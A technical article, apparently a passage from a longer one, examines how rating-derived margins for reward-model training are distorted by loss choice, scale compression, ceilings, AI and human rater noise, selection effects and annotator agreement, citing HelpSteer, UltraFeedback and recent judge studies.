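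Meta observed this kind of shift in its own reward model. Adding a margin pushed the scores on test responses towards the extremes and began to split them into two groups, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes in the distribution of rewards. The shift matters to a developer who uses the size of the reward rather than just checking which response is better.

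### Using the margin as a weight

Wang and colleagues, who worked with stated strengths coded 1, 2 and 3, moved the margin outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

Wang and colleagues compare the scaled loss to sampling strong preferences more often. A pair with a margin of 3 affects training as much as three copies of the same pair with a margin of 1. They also put both the margin loss and the scaled loss into DPO's objective, but the arithmetic is easier to follow for a reward model.

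Take a pair with a margin of 3 that the reward model already ranks correctly, with a reward gap of 1. The three losses are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{plain:}\quad & -\log \sigma(1) = 0.313\\
\text{margin:}\quad & -\log \sigma(1 - 3) = 2.127\\
\text{scaled:}\quad & -3 \log \sigma(1) = 0.940
\end{aligned}
$$

Wang and colleagues see the 2.127 as a weakness of the margin loss, because such a high loss on a correctly ranked pair might lead training away from predictions that were already right. This doesn't seem quite right for the pair itself, since lowering its margin loss always widens the reward gap in the correct direction. Any harm would have to come from the effect of large updates on other pairs.

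The size of the loss is also a poor guide to the size of the update. What matters is the slope, meaning how fast the loss falls as the reward gap widens. The slope is $\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the plain loss, $\sigma(m - \Delta)$ for the margin loss and $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ for the scaled loss. For a margin of 3, this gives:

| Reward gap | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
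| −1 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

At a reward gap of 1, the margin loss is more than twice the scaled loss, but their slopes are almost the same. The two losses differ much more at other gaps. The scaled loss is steepest for strong preferences that the reward model gets wrong, and it has little effect on a pair once the model ranks it correctly by a wide gap. The margin loss never has a slope above 1, but it keeps widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

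Multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change where its minimum is. If 75% of raters prefer A and every label has a weight of 3, the average loss is three times as high at every reward gap, and its lowest point is still at 1.10. The weights matter when they differ. If the raters who preferred A gave a margin of 3 and those who preferred B gave a margin of 1, the best gap would be

$$\Delta = \log \frac{0.75 \times 3}{0.25 \times 1} = \log 9 \approx 2.20.$$

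This is the same gap as if 90% of raters had preferred A. Weights also matter across pairs, because a reward model can't fit every label perfectly and training will reduce its accuracy on low-weight pairs to improve it on high-weight ones.

The scaled loss therefore depends on the ratios between margins. Doubling every margin doubles every weight, which acts roughly like raising the learning rate, and developers tune that anyway. In the margin loss, doubling every margin changes the reward gaps the model is trained to produce. The scaled loss is safer for derived margins because developers don't have to decide how many units of reward equal one rating point. It still assumes that the steps between ratings are equal, since it weights a gap of 2 twice as much as a gap of 1.

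Another argument for the scaled loss, from Wang and colleagues, is that it gives the least weight to slight preferences, where annotators make more mistakes. The same should hold for ratings if small rating gaps are more often wrong than large ones. But a careless rating of 1 that creates a false gap of 4 counts four times as much as an error on a gap of 1.

### Coded margins and soft labels

A developer can sort the raw differences into a few groups by size and replace each difference with its group's number, such as 1 for a small gap, 3 for a medium one and 10 for a large one. In the example, the developer might code the 0.5 between A and B as 1, the 1.0 between A and C as 3, and the 2.5 between A and D as 10. A developer can do the same with stated strengths, replacing Wang and colleagues' 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 10.

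The codes strongly affect what the reward model trains on. If a dataset has equal numbers of small, medium and large gaps, the large ones carry half of the total weight under the codes 1, 2, 3 and 71% under 1, 3, 10. The best codes for one loss may be useless for another. Using 10 as a weight is equivalent to including the pair ten times. In the margin loss, the same code leaves the loss at 0.69 even when the reward gap reaches 10, although a reward gap of that size already implies that fewer than one rater in 20,000 would disagree.

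Another option is to turn the difference into a probability and train the reward model to match it. If $d$ is the difference between the ratings of A and B, the soft label is

$$q = \sigma(k \times d),$$

where $k$ is a number that the developer chooses, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = -q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - q)\log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The slope of this loss is zero when $\sigma(\Delta) = q$, so the best-fitting reward gap is exactly $k \times d$. For the differences in the example, the targets are:

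| Rating difference | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Unlike the other losses, the soft-label loss has a finite target even for a pair with a single label. If the ratings of A and B differ by 0.5 and $k$ is 1, a reward gap of 3 is too wide, and training will narrow it. Soft labels also make the main assumption explicit, since setting $k$ to 1 treats one rating point as one unit of reward. A developer can check the resulting percentages by asking people to compare some pairs directly.

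*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* describes a related method, by Lee and colleagues, that uses preference probabilities the researchers collected as training targets. These targets don't need $k$ because they are already probabilities. A developer who starts with ratings has to supply the conversion to probabilities.

The loss also determines how a tied pair affects training if a developer leaves it in the data. The plain loss gives the pair's arbitrary label as much weight as a clear win, and the margin loss with $m = 0$ does the same. The scaled loss gives the pair a weight of 0, which removes it from training. A soft label of 0.5 keeps the pair and pulls the two rewards together, which makes sense if the responses are equally good but not if the rating scale was too coarse to separate them.

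### The relabelling test

There is a simple way to find out how much of a margin's effect comes from the numbers on the scale. Replace the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 5, 9, and derive the pairs and margins again. As with any relabelling that keeps the order, every derived preference survives but the margins change:

| Ratings compared | Margin with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Margin with 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 |
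|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 against 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 against 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 against 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 against 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 against 1 | 4 | 8 |

Even the order of the margins changes. A pair rated 4 and 1 originally had a larger margin than a pair rated 5 and 3, but now has a smaller one. A developer who keeps only the pairs with the largest margins would therefore select different pairs.

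To run the test, a developer trains two reward models on the same pairs, one with each set of margins, and keeps everything else fixed. It's worth first rescaling the new margins to have the same average as the old ones, so that the test doesn't mix the effect of uneven steps with that of generally larger margins. Under the plain loss, the two runs are identical because it doesn't use the margins. Under the margin loss, the scaled loss or soft labels, the models may differ. Any difference comes from the numbering, since the raters gave the same answers in both cases.

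If the two models perform equally well, the developer doesn't need to worry about the exact spacing of the scale, although equal performance could also mean that the margins barely affect training. If one performs better, direct comparisons might explain why, for example by showing that people care more about the step from 4 to 5 than the step from 2 to 3.

The test works as described only when each response has one rating. If a developer averages several attribute scores, relabelling them first can change even the winner. Suppose one response has attribute scores of 5, 5, 3 and 2, and another has four 4s. The means are 3.75 and 4.00, so the second response wins. Relabelling 4 as 5 and 5 as 9 keeps the ratings in the same order, but the means become 5.75 and 5.00, so the first response wins. Anyone who derives preferences from averaged scores, as in datasets like UltraFeedback, is therefore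 assuming equal steps between ratings even before calculating a margin.

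## How rating scales compress differences

A margin can misstate how far apart two responses are because raters have to fit every opinion into a fixed set of numbers. Psychologists often model this by assuming that a rater forms an impression of quality, which can fall anywhere on a continuous line. Thresholds divide the line into regions, and the rater reports the number of the region that contains the impression. The difference between two ratings is therefore the number of thresholds between the two impressions. This number is a good measure of the distance between them only if the regions are narrow, equally wide and numerous enough to cover the best and worst responses.

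### Rounding, ceilings and uneven steps

Suppose a rater's thresholds on a 1–5 scale are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Responses with underlying qualities of 3.6 and 4.4 both get a 4, so their margin is 0. Responses with qualities of 3.4 and 3.6 get a 3 and a 4, so their margin is 1, even though the difference in quality is only a quarter as large.

Over many pairs, these rounding errors cancel. If the true difference is always 0.3 and the pairs are spread evenly along the middle of the scale, about 70% get a margin of 0 and 30% get a margin of 1, which averages to 0.3. But a training loss uses the margin of each pair, and each of these margins is off by either 0.3 or 0.7.

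A ceiling causes errors that don't cancel, because it can shrink a difference but never widen it. This rater gives a 5 to anything above 4.5. If responses A, B and C have qualities of 7, 5 and 3, their ratings are 5, 5 and 3. A is as far above B as B is above C, but the first margin is 0 and the second is 2. A ceiling affects more pairs when most of the responses are good. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, say that close agreement among raters at the end of a scale may be a ceiling effect. Three raters who all give a response a 5 may disagree about how good it is but have no higher number to give.

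The steps between ratings can also be uneven. A strict rater who saves 5 for flawless answers might give 2, 3, 4 and 5 to responses with typical qualities of 2, 3, 4 and 6. A lenient rater who gives a 5 to any answer without an obvious fault might give the same ratings to responses with typical qualities of 2, 3, 4 and 4.5. For both raters, the margin between a 4 and a 5 is 1, the same as between a 2 and a 3, but the difference in quality is twice as large for the strict rater and half as large for the lenient one.

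Taylor and colleagues simulated raters with five different sets of thresholds. The same underlying value got a 3 under one set, a 4 under two and a 5 under the other two. They conclude that average ratings can keep items in the right order while distorting the distances between them.

### How many levels AI judges use

A longer scale should reduce rounding, but only if judges use the extra numbers. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) evaluate 15,406 responses to 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts in five formats. In three formats, the judge saw one response at a time and gave an accept-or-reject verdict, a rating from 1 to 5, or a score from 0 to 100. In the other two, it compared responses with either one fixed response per prompt or every other response to the same prompt.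 Position bias affected both comparison formats, so they are a poor benchmark for the other three.

The simplest measure of crowding is the chance that two randomly drawn responses get the same score. If $p_k$ is the share of responses with score $k$, this chance is $\sum_k p_k^2$, and its inverse is the effective number of levels:

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}.$$

For example, if a judge gives a 5 to 40% of responses, a 4 to 40% and a 3 to 20%, the chance of a tie is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36. The scale then has 2.8 effective levels, whatever its official length. Across the three judges, Gondara and colleagues found:

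| Format | Chance of a tie | Effective levels | Prompts with a tied top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1–5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0–100 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |

The 0–100 scale has about twenty times as many numbers as the 1–5 scale but only about two to three times as many effective levels. A second measure, based on entropy, gives less weight to the most common scores. It yields 3.8–4.4 effective levels for the 1–5 scale and 9.1–12.4 for the 0–100 scale.

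On the 0–100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available numbers. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek gave 70% of the responses a score of 45, 65, 75 or 85, so the ten points between a 75 and an 85 are often only one or two steps for this judge. *Likert Scales*, a practical guide to rating scales (Ferrando, Morales-Vives and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar pattern in people, who usually group their marks on a continuous line into 5 to 11 clusters, most often 7.

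The tie rates in the table describe random pairs from the whole pool, but preference pairs contain two responses to the same prompt, where ties may be a bigger problem. If four responses drew their scores at random from four equally common levels, two or more would tie for the highest score 44% of the time. On the 1–5 scale, which has about four effective levels, this happened in 60–66% of prompts. The same calculation with eight levels gives 23%, compared with an observed 40–47% on the 0–100 scale. So ties must be more common near the top of the scale, or among responses to the same prompt, than in the pool as a whole.

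GPT-4's original UltraFeedback scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. For 28% of the prompts in this sample, two or more responses tie for the highest score. The scores seem to be the overall ones from 1 to 10, since they average 6.45.

The extra levels seem to carry some information. The response that a judge scored highest was also GPT-4's top choice, or tied for it, in 48–58% of prompts on the 1–5 scale and 54–62% on the 0–100 scale. A random choice would match 36% of the time. But these figures measure agreement with another AI judge, and the two could make the same mistakes.

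Some statistics understate the harm from ties. For two of the three judges, the accept-or-reject format scored highest on Kendall's $\tau_b$, a common measure of how well two rankings agree, because $\tau_b$ partly discounts tied pairs. Suppose the correct order is *a*, *b*, *c*, and a judge accepts *a* and *b* but rejects *c*. The value of $\tau_b$ is about 0.82, which is high, but a developer who breaks the tie at random will pick *a* only half the time.

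Gondara and colleagues then fine-tuned 66 models on different selections of the responses, using DeepSeek's scores for the selections that relied on a judge. Models trained on the highest-scored responses generally beat models trained on random ones, but the researchers could not detect any ordering among the five formats. With 300 test prompts, they could reliably detect only win-rate differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more, so smaller differences between the formats may exist. The models learned from single responses, so the experiment doesn't show how ties and crowded scores affect training with margins.

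All these results come from greedy decoding, in which the judge outputs its single most probable answer. Scores computed from the judge's token probabilities would have far fewer ties.

### Changing only the range

If a score measured quality on a stable scale, changing the range from 0–5 to 0–100 would do little more than multiply it by 20. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* by changing the range while keeping the responses, criteria and judge the same. GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 of its own responses on thirteen ranges, including familiar ones such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and odd ones such as −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48.

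The researchers converted all the scores to a common 0–100 scale. Across the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of the scores differed from the 0–5 score by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The unusual ranges raise these averages, but even with the ordinary 0–100 range, 10.7% of the scores differed by more than 10 points.

Rounding can't explain shifts of this size. After conversion, neighbouring whole numbers on the 0–5 scale are 20 points apart, so rounding to the nearest one moves a score by at most 10 points. But some of the shifts may be ordinary variation between runs of the judge, which would occur even if the range stayed the same.

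For example, two responses rated 5 and 4 on the 0–5 scale become 100 and 80, a margin of 20.

| Shift | Margin for 5 against 4 | Margin for 5 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| Higher score falls by 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Lower score falls by 10 | 30 | 90 |
| Higher falls by 10, lower rises by 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Both fall by 10 | 20 | 80 |

If the two scores each shift 10 points toward each other, the small margin disappears, and larger shifts reverse the preference. The same 10-point shifts reduce the large margin by only a quarter. Neither margin changes if both scores shift equally in the same direction, so the effect depends on whether responses to the same prompt tend to shift together. If the shifts were independent, about 26% of pairs would include at least one response whose score moved by more than 10 points.

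The risk is probably higher for preference data than the overall average suggests. On tasks such as writing, open-ended chat and instruction following, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on maths, science and coding tasks with checkable answers. Sensitivity also varied widely by judge. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 ranges on science and maths questions, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

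This happens partly because judges favour familiar numbers. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80. Telling the model to give fully correct or excellent responses the maximum score cut the share of large shifts from 64.8% to 3.2% on a set of maths problems. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

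The results also show a clear ceiling, with GPT-5-mini giving the top score on the 0–5 scale in 78.9% of its evaluations. Two randomly chosen responses would therefore both get a 5 at least 62% of the time, so the scale had at most 1.6 effective levels. Gondara and colleagues found about four effective levels on a similar scale, probably partly because UltraFeedback deliberately includes weak models, whereas many of the prompts here were questions that a capable model answers correctly.

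### Compression compared with human ratings

Even a judge that produces few ties may rate responses closer together than people do. One way to measure this is the slope of the judge's ratings against human ratings. With a slope of 0.4, a response that people rate 2 points higher than another gets 0.8 points more from the judge on average.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calculated this slope for 258 essays by English learners, rated from 1 to 5 on six traits, including grammar and vocabulary. The five judges were three language models and two versions of Jev, a classifier that outputs a probability for each possible answer. Their slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, compared with 0.50 for one human rater against another.

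Human raters don't reach a slope of 1 because their random disagreements flatten it. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that 0.50 is too low a benchmark for the judges, whose ratings they compared with a steadier target, the average of two human ratings. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a judge with as much error as one human and no compression would have a slope of about

$$\frac{2 \times 0.50}{1 + 0.50} = 0.67.$$

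Against that figure, the judges kept roughly 45% to 65% of the difference that an uncompressed rater would show. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives another reason to be careful with such comparisons. Twelve judges scored the weakest fifth of a set of Brazilian exam essays 62 points above the human score on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. These gaps can make compression look more severe than it is. Some essays are in the top fifth partly because a human overrated them, so even a judge that didn't compress the scale would tend to score them lower.

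The essay results suggest that multiplying every margin by the same constant would not correct for compression, because a judge can shrink some differences more than others. One version of Jev had a slope of 0.49 for syntax but 0.14 for vocabulary, so a 2-point gap in human ratings would shrink to about 1 point for syntax and 0.3 for vocabulary. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Jev on other tasks. When Jev rated humour, the slope was 0.20, and 59% of its scores fell in the middle fifth of the scale, compared with 20% of the average human ratings. Its relevance scores, however, were more spread out than the human ones.

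The essay judges also avoided the top of the scale. Human raters gave a 4 or 5 in 36% of cases, but no judge did so more than 4.2% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters had learned to judge the essays against the work of other learners, and that the written descriptions didn't convey this standard. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most of GPT-5-mini's scores were at the maximum. Either pattern makes it hard to tell a good response from an excellent one.

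Human ratings can also cluster around a few values. Rao and Callison-Burch used a sample of HelpSteer2 responses that humans had rated for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Always guessing the most common rating for each attribute matched the human label 60% of the time, more often than any of the five judges did. With labels this concentrated, two random responses would tie on an attribute at least 36% of the time on average.

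### Whether averaging helps

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether they can treat ratings as measurements. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) searched three psychology journals for all articles that mentioned Likert rating scales, and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as measurements. They show that doing so can produce a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or reverse the order of two groups.

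A ceiling on the rating scale is enough to reverse the order of two responses. Suppose the scale stops at 5, and three raters all think the first response has a quality of 5, so each gives it a 5. Two of them put the second response's quality at 7 and the third puts it at 3, so its ratings are 5, 5 and 3. The second response has the higher average quality (5.67 against 5) but the lower average rating (4.33 against 5), because the third rater could express a low opinion in full while the other two could not show how far above 5 they placed the response.

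Carifio and Perla, in *Resolving the 50-year debate around using and misusing Likert scales*, defend the usual practice, arguing that the sum of several related ratings behaves like a measurement even if each rating alone is ordinal. As a rule of thumb, they recommend using at least eight related items. They also cite simulations in which the F-test, a standard test for differences between group averages, worked well even when the data violated its assumptions. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) defends a similar position for factor analysis, which looks for the common causes behind sets of ratings.

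Averaging can help because different items may have different thresholds. Two responses with qualities of 3.6 and 4.4 tie on an item whose thresholds are 3.5 and 4.5, but an item with a threshold at 4.0 would separate them. With enough such items, the average rises fairly smoothly with quality. According to Ferrando and colleagues, sums are almost perfectly linear when each item's thresholds are evenly spaced and symmetrical around the middle of the scale. The worst case is when most thresholds are at one end. If two responses are both good enough to get a 5 on every item, averaging more items won't separate them.

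Liddell and Kruschke say that averaging several ordinal ratings doesn't even reduce the problems they found. The example of items with different thresholds makes this seem too strong as a general rule, but Carifio and Perla's defence doesn't cover most derived margins either. UltraFeedback has four attribute scores, and the HelpSteer2 team's goodness formula uses three. A margin in helpfulness alone uses one rating per response, and Carifio and Perla say that researchers should very rarely analyse a single item. The F-test simulations concern group averages, whereas a margin compares two individual responses. A Likert scale's items are also supposed to measure one thing, while truthfulness and helpfulness can conflict.

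### Small gaps near the top

Rounding and the ceiling together make some margins much less informative than others. With thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, and no upper limit on quality, each pair of ratings is compatible with a range of true differences:

| Ratings | Margin | Possible difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | less than 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | anything |
| 4 and 3 | 1 | between 0 and 2 |
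| 5 and 4 | 1 | anything above 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 2 | between 1 and 3 |
| 5 and 2 | 3 | anything above 2 |

Compression obscures the size of a difference most when two ratings are close together near the top of the scale. A 5 against a 4 could mean that the answers are nearly tied or that one is outstanding and the other adequate. A 5 against a 2 guarantees a substantial difference, though it also sets no upper limit on its size. These ranges assume that the rater applies the thresholds perfectly, and random rating errors would widen them. Uneven steps between ratings add to the problem because raters may disagree about what earns a 5.

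A rating of 1 has the same weakness, since it covers everything from poor to useless. This matters less for most preference data, because developers usually choose the highest-rated response to each prompt, and with capable models the other responses are often good too. A soft label of 0.5 is especially hard to justify for a pair of 5s.

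## How rater noise distorts a score difference

Even on a fine scale with no ceiling, a rating can be off because the rater is generous, strict or careless. A simple model splits each rating into three parts:

$$R = q + \ell + e.$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the response, $\ell$ is the rater's general leniency, and $e$ is random error, which would come out differently if the same rater scored the response again. If one rater scores both responses, leniency cancels:

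$$R_A - R_B = (q_A - q_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

If rater 1 scores A and rater 2 scores B, the difference in leniency stays in the gap:

$$R_A - R_B = (q_A - q_B) + (\ell_1 - \ell_2) + (e_A - e_B).$$

Suppose A and B both deserve a 3. A rater who adds half a point to everything gives both 3.5, so the gap is 0. If a rater who subtracts half a point scores B instead, B gets 2.5 and the gap is 1.

AI judges differ in leniency too. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five language models scored the same answers to MT-Bench questions from 1 to 10. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the answers of every model tested. Such leniency would distort the score difference between two responses if Gemini scored one and Claude the other, but not if the same judge scored both.

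Even when one judge scores every answer, the score difference can depend on which judge it is. Qwen 2.5 7B gave all five models averages between 7.87 and 8.02 and scored Gemini's answers and its own equally, while Claude scored Gemini's answers 2.69 points above Qwen's. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), when one judge scores two systems on the same benchmark prompts, the judge's leniency and the prompts' difficulty cancel, but any bias the judge has in favor of one system remains.

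In HelpSteer, each response had a single annotator, so the four ratings for a prompt could come from four people. HelpSteer2 had the same annotators rate both responses, so their leniency should cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. But if HelpSteer2 selected the three closest ratings separately for each response, the two averages could come from partly different people, and some leniency would remain in the difference.

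When the random errors in two ratings are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add in the gap between the ratings instead of cancelling. If each rating's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap's error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.71. If the ratings come from different people whose leniency also has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, that figure rises to 1.0.

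### The reliability of a gap

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that isn't random error. A reliability of 0.8 means 20% of the variance is error. The difference between two ratings is usually less reliable than the ratings themselves, because subtraction removes whatever the two responses have in common and keeps the errors of both.

Let the ratings of both responses have variance $\sigma^2$ and reliability $\rho$, and let $r$ be the correlation between them. The variance of the gap is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, of which $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ is error. The reliability of the gap is therefore

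$$\rho_{\text{gap}} = 1 - \frac{1-\rho}{1-r} = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}.$$

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of the gaps is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the correlation rises to 0.7, the gaps' reliability falls to 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, so two thirds of the variance in the gaps is error even though the ratings are as reliable as before.

| Correlation between the two ratings | Gap reliability if ratings have 0.8 | Gap reliability if ratings have 0.9 |
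|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Ratings of responses to the same prompt are likely to correlate. Most models can name the capital of France and most will struggle with questions about an obscure medieval poet, so a prompt's difficulty moves both ratings in the same direction. The correlation should be higher if both responses come from the same model, as in HelpSteer. A rater who scores both responses also adds the same leniency to both ratings.

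A reliability figure for a whole dataset can mislead about individual pairs of responses in it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that checked responses against a ten-item list and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. A standard reliability coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the responses became more varied in quality, even though the judge's error rate stayed the same. A judge that looks reliable on a pool of strong and weak responses may be much less reliable on two similar ones.

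### Shrinking an observed gap

If a gap is partly error, the true gap is probably smaller. When quality and error both follow normal distributions, and nothing else suggests which response is better, the best estimate of the true gap is

$$\text{estimated gap} = \rho_{\text{gap}} \times \text{observed gap}.$$

With a gap reliability of 0.6, an observed gap of 2 becomes 1.2. With 0.33, it becomes 0.67. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

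The same assumptions give the probability that the higher-rated response is really better. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.8, the results are:

| Observed gap | Estimate, correlation 0.5 | Chance the order is right | Estimate, correlation 0.7 | Chance the order is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 73% | 0.17 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 89% | 0.33 | 82% |
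| 2 | 1.20 | 99% | 0.67 | 97% |

A wide score gap is therefore stronger evidence than a narrow one about which response is better, even when it exaggerates the difference in quality. This supports using the gap to filter or weight pairs, at least if large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies. That assumption fails if, for example, a rater sometimes enters a 1 by mistake.

Multiplying every gap in a dataset by 0.6 accomplishes little, because it has the same effect as lowering the coefficient on the margin loss or the learning rate under the scaled loss. Shrinkage is more useful when some gaps are more reliable than others. For example, a gap between two averages of three ratings each needs less shrinking than a gap between two single ratings.

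### Picking the best and the worst

Derived margins have another source of inflation, because developers choose the pairs by looking at the scores. Suppose four responses are equally good and each rating has a normally distributed error of 0.5 points. Every true gap is 0, but the response with the luckiest error gets the top score. The average margin then depends on the pairing rule:

| Pairing rule | Average margin when all four responses are equal |
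|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.56 |
| Best against a random other | 0.69 |
| Best against worst | 1.03 |

The 0.56 also applies to datasets with two responses per prompt, since labeling the higher-rated response "chosen" makes every margin positive. Pairing the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated one nearly doubles it. The inflation grows with the number of responses, and with ten equally good responses the average gap between the highest and lowest ratings is about 1.54.

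Selection adds much less when the responses differ in quality. If the four true qualities are spaced 1 point apart, the same errors raise the expected best-to-worst gap only from 3 to about 3.05, because the best response usually does get the highest score. UltraFeedback is therefore partly protected, because its responses come from a pool of 17 models, some much weaker than others. The inflation should be worse on prompts that all four models answer well, and in HelpSteer, where one model wrote all four responses and a single annotator rated each.

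*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) shows how scoring errors affect the choice of a winner. Its judge scored eight transcriptions of each of 39 tables in three rounds. 68.6% of the transcriptions got the same score in every round, but the same transcription or tied group came top in every round for only 41% of the tables. Ties cause part of this instability. When a fixed rule picked the earliest of the top-scoring transcriptions, the winner was the same in every round for 64% of the tables.

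### How well human raters agree

Each response in HelpSteer has only one rating, so the ratings can't be used to measure how much annotators disagreed. The HelpSteer paper reports an agreement of 0.383 (Fleiss' kappa), but for a separate evaluation in which 12 volunteers ranked the outputs of trained models.

In HelpSteer2, several annotators rated each response. Wang and colleagues measured their agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 4-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a 1-point one.

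| Version of the data | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings collected | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| Released dataset | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

Sources may quote HelpSteer2's helpfulness agreement as either 0.706 or 0.791. The 0.706 is for the data after the team and its vendor had clarified the guidelines, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and kept the three closest ratings per response. The 0.791 is for the released dataset, after the team also applied its 2-point limit on disagreement about helpfulness, which removed about 10% of the samples. Over the whole project, the vendor and the team discarded about half of the annotations.

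Some of the improvement is probably real. Clearer guidelines on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation, for example, should make annotators apply the same standard. But keeping the three closest of five ratings raises measured agreement even when annotators rate at random. The last filter also raises it, by removing the prompts with the most disagreement. The published figures don't separate these effects from better rating.

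Discarding ratings can also change the winner. Suppose five annotators rate response A's helpfulness 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, and everyone gives B a 3. A's average is 2.2, so B wins. If only the three closest ratings of A are kept (3, 3 and 4), its average rises to 3.33, so A wins and its annotators appear to agree well. The two low ratings may have been careless, or those annotators may have spotted an error the others missed. Samples had 3.41 annotators on average, so if each had either three or five, about a fifth had five and went through this selection.

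The agreement figures allow a rough estimate of how reliable the gaps are. Quadratic weighted kappa approximates the reliability of one annotator's rating. Averaging three ratings with independent errors raises a reliability of $\rho$ to $3\rho/(1+2\rho)$, so the initial 0.465 becomes 0.72 and the final 0.791 becomes 0.92. If the two responses' scores correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the gap is 0.45 using the initial figure and 0.84 using the final one. The true value is probably between these, because filtering inflates the final figure. Differences in leniency between annotators also lower kappa, so gaps between ratings from the same annotators may be more reliable than this estimate suggests.

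HelpSteer's score gaps are probably much noisier. If its annotators agreed about as well as HelpSteer2's did at first (0.465), and scores for the same prompt correlated at only 0.3, the reliability of a gap would be (0.465 − 0.3)/0.7, or about 0.24. About three quarters of the variance in its helpfulness gaps would be error.

### How much AI judges disagree with themselves

Researchers can measure an AI judge's random error by having it score the same response repeatedly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, rate pairs of responses to 29 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10, with 50 ratings per response. The reliability of a single rating was 0.58 for one judge and 0.77 for the other, and repeated ratings typically varied by about 0.6 points.

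With an error of 0.6 points per rating, the scores of two equally good responses would differ by about 0.68 points on average if the judge rated each once. That is larger than the actual gaps in Yagubyan's pairs, which averaged 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini after averaging 50 ratings. These pairs were a hard test because both responses were deliberately good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4. Pairs in preference data often differ more, but those from strong models may be just as close.

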